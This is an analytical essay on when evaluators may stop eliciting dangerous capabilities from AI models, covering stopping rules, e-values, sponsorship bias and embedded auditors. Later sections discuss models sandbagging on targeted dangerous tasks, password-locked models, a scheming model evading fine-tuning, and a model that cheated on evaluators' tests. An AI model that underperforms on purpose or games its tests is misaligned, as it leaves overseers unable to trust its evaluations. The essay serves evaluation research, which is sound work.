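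I. J. Good liked to joke that a frequentist could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch and stopping while the results were favorable, but a Bayesian could not. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Mayo, 2013) argues that the Bayesian is the one allowed to cheat, because a frequentist has to report the error rate of the whole procedure, including repeated looks at the data, while a Bayesian may ignore those looks. Mayo also cites a concession by Berger and Wolpert, who defended the Bayesian side, that a researcher who samples until the Bayesian's own 95% interval excludes zero can lead the Bayesian, by honest means, to conclude that an effect exists. They replied that this is misleading only from a frequentist's viewpoint.

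*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) shows when an experiment can be certain to raise a Bayesian's confidence in a hypothesis. This can't happen if her probabilities obey the standard axioms, because the probabilities she might hold afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal the one she holds now. It can happen only if her prior breaks those axioms, as one spread evenly over an infinite range does.

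In her ten-round plan, the evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model has the capability. The chance that at least one round succeeds is 9.7%, and she would then be certain that the model has it. The chance that all ten fail is 90.3%, and her probability would then drop to 0.3%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities still average 10%. She can't design a search that is sure to reassure her, as long as she counts everything that happens in it.

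The dispute over stopping rules hardly matters when every attempt fails. Ten failures in ten rounds have the same probability whether the evaluator planned ten rounds or ran out of money, and further testing can't turn a success into a failure. A regulator still has a reason to ask which rule the evaluator used. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) defends the view that noninformative stopping rules leave the evidence unchanged, but the argument for ignoring them in a decision assumes that the decision won't influence which rules other people choose later. A regulator's decisions do influence this, because if a regulator accepts searches that end whenever the developer likes, other developers will learn to end theirs early.

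### Where the Bayesian defence fails

The defence assumes that the reader has all the data and that the decision to stop depended on no other relevant information. An evaluator who wants a null result can violate either assumption.

When the evaluator hides batches, the reader sees only ten clean runs. The reader is deciding whether the model succeeds 10% of the time or never, and starts with a 10% probability that it can succeed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would produce a clean batch 35% of the time, so the reader lowers that probability to 3.7%. But the evaluator would have found a clean batch to report from such a model 88% of the time, so the probability should fall only to 8.9%. If she was willing to run batches without limit, the clean batch is no evidence. Readers who have only the report can't make this correction because they don't know about the selection.

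She can also stop for a reason that she leaves out of her report. Suppose the model reaches step 30 of a 32-step attack in the eighth run, and she ends the test because the next run might succeed. "No successes in eight runs" is accurate, but a reader would count it as evidence against the capability, even though she stopped because she saw evidence for it. METR's rule that an evaluator's discretion must not lower a score is meant to prevent both practices.

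An evaluator who deliberately chooses weak methods is harder to catch, because she doesn't have to hide any runs. Suppose she knowingly uses a scaffold as poor as the crashing one, with a 2% detection probability per attempt, while readers assume 30%. After ten failures, they put the chance that the model has the capability at 0.3% instead of 8.3%. A reader who thinks she was equally likely to pick the weak method or the strong one should arrive at 4.5%, about 14 times the published 0.3%. The detection probability that readers assign should therefore depend on who chose the method and what they stood to gain, which can't be calculated from the results.

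### Registration and logs

The oldest remedy is to write down the stopping rule before testing starts. McPherson wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of looks at the data. Kaur proposes that AI developers register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before they make deployment decisions. For elicitation, it would be useful to register the methods, the budget for each, and a minimum number of rounds. The evaluator could run more rounds than the minimum, just as a trial can continue past a non-binding futility boundary, but not fewer.

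Registration stops the evaluator from changing her stopping rule after she has seen the results, but she can still register a poor search, or run private pilots and then register the set-ups that failed to elicit the capability. It also suits elicitation less well than drug trials, because she is supposed to change her method in response to what goes wrong. Having to register every prompt in advance would make her search worse.

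Logging every attempt addresses the problem of private pilots. An unreleased model runs on the developer's own computers, which can record each run automatically, so a complete log should take little extra work. A reader of the invented case would then see all the batches. If a null result required all 50 runs to be clean, the evaluator would get one 0.5% of the time instead of 88%. But the developer still controls the log and would have to give outsiders a way to check that it is complete. Runs on an earlier version of the model could easily be left out of it.

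Developers are far from doing this. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur's template for reporting a null result also includes the prior odds and the costs behind the evidence threshold, which would show whether a developer had picked a prior that reduced the evidence it needed.

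### Methods that allow stopping at any time

Some statistical methods stay valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. One approach divides the permitted error over an endless series of tests. She might allow 2.5% at the first look and 1.25% at the second, halving the allowance each time, so the total never exceeds 5%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores geometric schedules like this one, combined with a requirement that a result be significant repeatedly before it counts.

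A newer approach uses e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data whose average would be at most 1 if the hypothesis under test were true. It works like a bet. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that a set-up succeeds less than 10% of the time, and a sceptic maintains that the rate is 10% or higher. She starts with $1. Every failure multiplies her money by 1.1, and every success multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is

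1.1(1 − p) + 0.1p = 1.1 − p

which is at most 1 whenever the sceptic is right. Her money then has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long she plays and whenever she chooses to look. She can make her claim, with 95% confidence, as soon as she has $20.

That takes 32 failures in a row, only three more than the fixed plan of 29. If one run succeeds, she needs 56 failures in total, and she can keep going without any penalty for having checked the results. The fixed plan doesn't allow this, so an evaluator whose 25th run succeeds will be tempted to start again.

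If she does start again, the guarantee no longer holds. She can make a false claim up to 23% of the time by playing five separate games and reporting only the best. Averaging her final stakes over all five games would restore the guarantee, but only someone with the full log can check that she did so. The result also applies only to the set-up she tested, so she can validly win the bet with a weak scaffold.

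### Reading the transcripts

A third party who reads the transcripts of failed runs can notice a weak scaffold, because the transcripts usually show whether the model refused, ran out of tokens or lost its notes. Transcript review is therefore the best of these remedies against deliberately weak methods, but it covers only the methods that someone tried.

Reviewers also have to sample. If 15 of 300 failed runs contain a fixable fault and the reviewer reads 30 at random, she will miss all 15 about one time in five. Long agent runs take hours to read, so she may read fewer than 30.

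The recent reviews followed visible incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) describes how METR investigates incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR and Redwood Research used outside access to document how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No similar event prompts anyone to investigate a null result, because a missed capability causes no incident until someone uses it.

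### What sponsorship does to results

Medical researchers have measured how study results vary with who pays for the study. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often (95% interval 17% to 37%) and favourable conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

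Cochrane's reviewers could not explain the difference with the usual checks for bias. Sponsored studies hid treatment assignments from patients and doctors at least as well as other studies, and did no worse on random allocation, follow-up or selective reporting. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The rest of the difference could come from choices the checks don't cover, such as an easy comparison drug, or from companies mainly running trials on products they already expect to work. An evaluator who picks a weak elicitation method would also pass a checklist like this.

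The evidence about harms, the closest parallel to an evaluator looking for danger, is much weaker. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported favourable harms results, and the confidence interval for sponsored studies ran from 36% less often to almost three times as often. The review therefore supports a general suspicion of sponsors better than it supports any particular figure for missed dangers.

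More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of 303 trials with industry funding alone and in 80% of 106 with mixed funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample because successful trials attract citations, but the figures are a reason not to expect much from a published plan alone.

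AI developers' incentives are more mixed. They profit from showing that a model is capable, and a scaffold that makes it a better programmer may also make it a better hacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have also applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the model needed them. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a developer cutting elicitation short to get a null result. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders have rarely seen the logs that would reveal one.

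The existing assessments concern the conditions in which it could happen. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve safety frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues note that independent oversight in other dangerous industries helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

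Bova and colleagues add that voluntary testing may produce a race to the bottom, in which rivals have little reason to adopt strong methods. They report that in earlier models of competition between AI companies, the companies typically sacrifice safety under a wide range of assumptions. These results come from models, and it is uncertain how closely real companies follow them.

### How far embedded evaluators reach

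In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the terms, under which the evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models, and the processes that train them, are aligned. The terms don't list elicitation effort, so the evaluators would check it only as part of the company's commitments, and they can't verify a commitment to elicit "as appropriate".

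Employee-level access could still help a great deal, because it could let an evaluator see discarded batches, unfinished scaffolds and the messages in which a team decided to stop. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and required evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

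Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties don't seem to have silenced METR, which publicly criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies.

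OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge as Amodei. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

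The law regulates elicitation effort mostly through developers' own safety frameworks. California's SB-53 holds developers to what they promised in their frameworks, so a company that promised little about elicitation has few commitments to breach. The EU's Code of Practice adds criteria, including a safety margin for under-elicitation, but an auditor who confirms that a margin exists still doesn't know whether the company searched well enough for the capability. To judge that, she would need to see the full log, test the method on a positive control, and have the time and money to run a few rounds of elicitation herself.

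## Why has no stopping criterion been accepted?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (April 2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that evaluators will always find some way to improve a model's score, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation they should do. They considered requiring more effort than an attacker would probably put in, with skilled work counting for more than unskilled work. They thought this was likely too conservative and a poor use of effort, and left the question open. METR had published its exit condition a year earlier, so a lack of proposals doesn't explain why no rule has been accepted.

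### Criteria for part of the problem

Later work does claim criteria, but for narrower questions. AISI's optstop determines when an evaluator has repeated a task often enough. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) offers a test for declaring that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and declares the capability absent only if her results would be very unlikely under that assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

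They also give a sequential version, based on Wald's test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But with a threshold of 10% and a 5% chance of error, no valid test can declare absence after 28 straight failures, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail 28 times in a row 5.2% of the time. An evaluator needs at least 29, whenever she checks the results, so the sequential version can save trials only compared with longer tests that allow a few successes. If she tests ten capabilities and divides the permitted error equally among them, the minimum rises to 51 straight failures on each.

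This is a stopping criterion, but only for one set-up. Shah and colleagues were asking when an evaluator may stop looking for a better set-up.

### There is always another method

Even studies designed to find where scores level off leave methods untried. McFadyen and colleagues used one standard scaffold throughout and left out strategies such as branching into several lines of attack or using a checker to guide the search. They regard their results as a conservative lower bound. More attempts with the same method can also keep raising scores. METR cites AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

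But people can still decide to stop when the list of methods is endless. AlphaCode's last 15 points took a thousand times as many attempts as its first 15. Software testers can always run another test, yet they still calculate a release date. The hypothetical evaluator stops after ten rounds although she could make an eleventh. The endless list only rules out a criterion that requires her to have tried everything.

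An evaluator deciding whether to stop doesn't know how likely the next untried method is to make a large difference. Past experience would help if it carried over, but AISI says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

### Nobody sees the true capability

To measure how often a stopping rule misses a capability, evaluators would have to know which models really had it. Bova and colleagues could calculate how far their simulated tests underestimated a model because they had set the true level of danger themselves, but an evaluator of a real model has only her own results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI models, similarly argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

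Evaluators could indirectly measure how often null results are wrong by retesting old ones with better methods and counting how many they overturn. In the worked example, ten failed rounds leave a 0.3% chance that the model has the capability, or 2.4% if one capability in five is out of reach of the methods used. To rule out the higher figure at 95% confidence, evaluators would have to retest about 124 similar null results without overturning any.

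There seems to be no record of how often null results are later overturned. *Frontier Lag* comes fairly close, since it estimates how often papers in five applied fields understate what models can do and checks whether they report enough for readers to judge. A record of overturned results would also undercount missed capabilities, because if a capability needs a method that nobody has invented, the later team will fail too and the null result will look sound. It could still be used to identify a bad stopping rule. If 10 of 124 results were overturned, that would show that evaluators were stopping much too early, even if other misses remained undetected.

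Positive controls would also help. Neither method measures the error rate for the model under test, but together they would give evaluators much better estimates than they have now.

### Nobody agrees what a miss costs

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a standard for studies of how much an AI model helps people do harm. It argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should recruit enough participants to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. But a study that only just meets this standard also has a 5% chance of missing that effect, which is a surprising choice if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

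Requiring a fixed detection rate also implies a dollar value for the loss from a missed capability. The hypothetical evaluator would need nine rounds for a 95% chance of finding the capability. With her other numbers unchanged, nine rounds is the right plan only if missing it would cost between about $26 million and $37 million. Someone who puts the loss at $5 million or $500 million has good reason to reject the 95% standard.

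This disagreement over cost matters less when evaluators know how likely their methods are to detect a capability, because higher stakes then lengthen the search only modestly. Solving the previous problem, by measuring those probabilities, would therefore greatly reduce the disagreement.

People also disagree about what counts as missing a capability. Shah and colleagues point out that a threshold such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the harm leaves much undefined, including which weapons are in scope. Ethics and cost prevent evaluators from testing the whole process, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Two evaluators could therefore agree on how bad it would be to miss a capability and still disagree about whether a model had it.

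### Methods that appear after release

A search that seems thorough may look shallow a few months later, once better elicitation techniques exist. Shah and colleagues warn that if a developer deploys a model widely without much elicitation, somebody may later discover a technique that shows the model needed stronger safeguards. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

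Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for everyone who works on machine learning. It proposes treating a deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing changes, and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. The evaluator then only has to show that the elicitation was good enough to last until the next test. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, so that the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access.

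A developer that publishes a model's weights has no control over the model afterwards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that these developers should run their elicitation before release. It expects more continued monitoring from companies that keep their models private, since they can observe how users elicit new abilities. These users in effect run extra rounds of elicitation at their own expense, and a company that reads the results can correct a decision to stop too early.

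Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may depend less on scaffolds and special tools, which would leave less for later researchers to find. They call this very uncertain. Starace found that a stronger model can gain more from its scaffold, which is some evidence against their suggestion.

New methods therefore rule out a permanent criterion for any model. A criterion with an expiry date is still possible for a model whose weights are private. The Frontier Model Forum already suggests expiry dates for test results.

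### The release date comes first

AISI reports that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Some now need hundreds of millions of tokens. If one round of elicitation takes three working days, ten rounds in sequence take six weeks. Three teams working in parallel could finish in about two weeks, but each would plan its next round without knowing why the others' attempts had failed, so the rounds would probably be less useful.

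A deadline explains why a particular search ended, but a criterion is still possible because the developer can decide in advance what happens if time runs out, for example that the model ships with the stronger safeguards. Developers can also start earlier, because an alarm set well below the threshold gives evaluators time to search and the company time to prepare safeguards. The deadline is more of an obstacle to acceptance, since a criterion could delay the launches of the companies that would have to adopt it.

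### Outdoing the attacker

The best argument for basing the stopping point on attackers' effort is that a hidden ability can't help an attacker who never finds it. For misuse, evaluators only have to search further than attackers would, which is a finite amount of work. Shah and colleagues come close to this standard. They define elicitation as aiming for the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated attacker would carry out, but they reject the demand to exceed that effort.

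Even Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt most claims based on evaluations, accept that the approach could work in principle. Evaluators can use versions of the model without safety training and fine-tune them for the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if attackers steal the weights, so the argument depends on the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart also think today's evaluations fall well short of the standard.

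The evaluator has to outdo all the attackers combined. If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding the right method, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. Redwood appropriately compares a team of testers with the whole pool of lone terrorists. The comparison is much harder for governments because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, information about their abilities is classified. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks that promise to match realistic attackers give few specifics.

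Shah and colleagues don't explain why they consider extra effort wasteful, but a likely reason is that the same people could be building safeguards. To save effort when testing safeguards, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team advantages that make up for its limited time, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. When eliciting a capability, an evaluator could similarly start the model partway through a task or supply a hint that an attacker would have to work out.

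Another limit comes from what the attacker could do without the model. METR describes dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the average cost of a success. Suppose an attempt costs $200 and a human expert would do the same job for $20,000. The model is cheaper only if it succeeds in more than 1% of attempts. An evaluator can rule that out at 95% confidence with 299 straight failures, which cost about $60,000. By the rule of three, such a test costs about three times the expert's fee, whatever each attempt costs.

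This would be an unusually concrete stopping rule for repeated runs. It fails if no expert would take the job, as with most biological weapons, if the model can do something that no person can, or if an attacker wants thousands of copies working at once. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that sophisticated attackers may prefer to do the work themselves until models offer them new abilities or dangerous automation at scale.

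Under this standard, the evaluator stops when she can document that she has outdone a described pool of attackers. The strongest evidence against it would be cases where people with less money and skill elicited a capability that professional evaluators had failed to elicit. So a record of overturned null results would need to include who overturned each one and with what resources. If only well-funded laboratories had overturned them, the standard would look sound for attackers such as amateurs and criminal groups.

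### No upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart mainly argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. Their leading example is GPT-4 Turbo's jump on the buffer-overflow tasks. Shah and colleagues cite the same result as a reason to elicit more thoroughly, so the disagreement is over what the result implies.

Tests of the components of a dangerous activity can give little assurance about the whole activity, even without dramatic jumps in capability, because a model can learn during a task from the material in front of it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that narrowly fails every component and so looks safe, but might pick up the missing skills while it works.

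Developers use early-warning tests in the hope that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones, but a single improvement, such as a better elicitation method, could produce both at once. Evaluators also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices a biological threat no person has considered.

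If they are right, the evaluator may stop whenever the money would do more good elsewhere, but she may never report that the capability is absent. A successful elicitation indicates the latest point at which the developer must act, but a failed one doesn't show that it is safe to wait. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly recommends that a provider publish its result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions. It adds that restricting access to the model is a rational hedge if the provider can't limit what others will elicit, and concedes that this counts against its own argument about how to govern offensive AI.

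The position is strongest against claims to have proved that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence "on its own", so one backed by a good positive control could still count as strong evidence. Some upper bounds are also hard to doubt, even without a long search. For example, a model that can't write a working ten-line program won't be able to hack into a bank.

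Kaur replaces the general claim with a calculated boundary, comparing an unsafe model with an acceptable one that causes the harm half as often. If the unsafe model causes the harm in more than about 1.4 of every 100,000 trials, a run of 100,000 trials without the harm can at least halve the odds that the tested model is unsafe. For rarer harms, Kaur wants developers to provide another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. A procedure that separates capable models from incapable ones more sharply would move the boundary.

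A long record of null results that held up under serious attempts to overturn them would be evidence against Barnett and Thiergart's argument about misuse. Models with published weights would provide the best test, because outsiders can keep probing them for years. The record would have little bearing on a model that acts on its own, because it would contain only the abilities that people had managed to find.

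### Bounding some risks

Redwood argues that elicitation can put an upper limit on a risk if the developer has a good substitute for the person or model it fears. This substitute, which Redwood calls a bounding adversary, must be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get out of the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation does the same for what the model might do by itself if something in its deployment unlocks behaviour that the tests did not.

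Public progress in elicitation doesn't necessarily spoil the comparison between testers and attackers, because both can read the same papers.

For the argument about the model itself, the developer first lists the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag, avoid harmful tasks, or imitate what a person would say instead of working out the best answer. Training the model to help with every request should remove widespread habits, such as refusing harmful tasks. The remaining worry is that the model sandbags on only a few important tasks. To address this, the developer fine-tunes the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others.

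Redwood illustrates the difficulty with ten dangerous tasks split at random, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task falls in the test set and is never trained on. If it sandbags on three of the ten, the chance that all three fall in the test set is 8%. Training is therefore likely to remove sandbagging from a model that does it on many tasks. A model that sandbags on few tasks is more likely to keep doing it, though a single oddly poor result may look suspicious. Redwood expects this tension to make sandbagging difficult in some cases, and much easier where nobody knows what score to expect.

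A developer that takes this approach stops when it has evidence for every step of the argument. A hundred more prompts would add little if the developer still lacks evidence that fine-tuning removes sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious hacking, lists some of the evidence, including a documented process, independent review of the transcripts, adherence to outside guidelines such as METR's, and fine-tuning. The template doesn't specify how much elicitation to require, and suggests setting cautious capability thresholds to allow for the remaining uncertainty.

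The template is also more confident than Redwood about fine-tuning. According to the template, a scheming model could not get past fine-tuning without a sudden and significant jump in ability, which the developer might notice by following the trend across related models. Redwood worries about more ordinary failures, such as a developer having too few demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations because it rewards good results instead of showing the model what to do. But a model could keep its best strategies out of training by never trying them.

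Stress tests on password-locked models are the most direct evidence in this dispute. Failing to recover the hidden ability would count heavily against Redwood's approach, but recovering it counts for less, as Redwood acknowledges, because the researchers designed the model to underperform. Researchers also can't run the test on an ability they don't know how to produce.

Redwood also thought that models at the time were not capable enough to sandbag in a targeted way, so a developer could rely on prompting alone if it could show that this was true of its model. That judgement predates GPT-5.6 Sol, which frequently cheated on METR's tests. The cheating isn't evidence of sandbagging, because it raises scores rather than lowering them, but a developer should no longer assume that a model pays no attention to how its tests work.

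On misuse, Redwood's position is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that well-equipped evaluators could elicit more from a model than weak attackers could while the weights are secure. They disagree mainly about models acting for themselves, and much of that disagreement depends on whether people can produce or recognise examples good enough to train on. Redwood notes that a person can spend a week judging or constructing an action that takes an agent five minutes, so fine-tuning on such examples might keep working until models are far better than people. Barnett and Thiergart reply in effect that people cannot demonstrate an ability nobody has. The result most likely to settle the disagreement would be a model showing an ability in use after fine-tuning had failed to reveal it.
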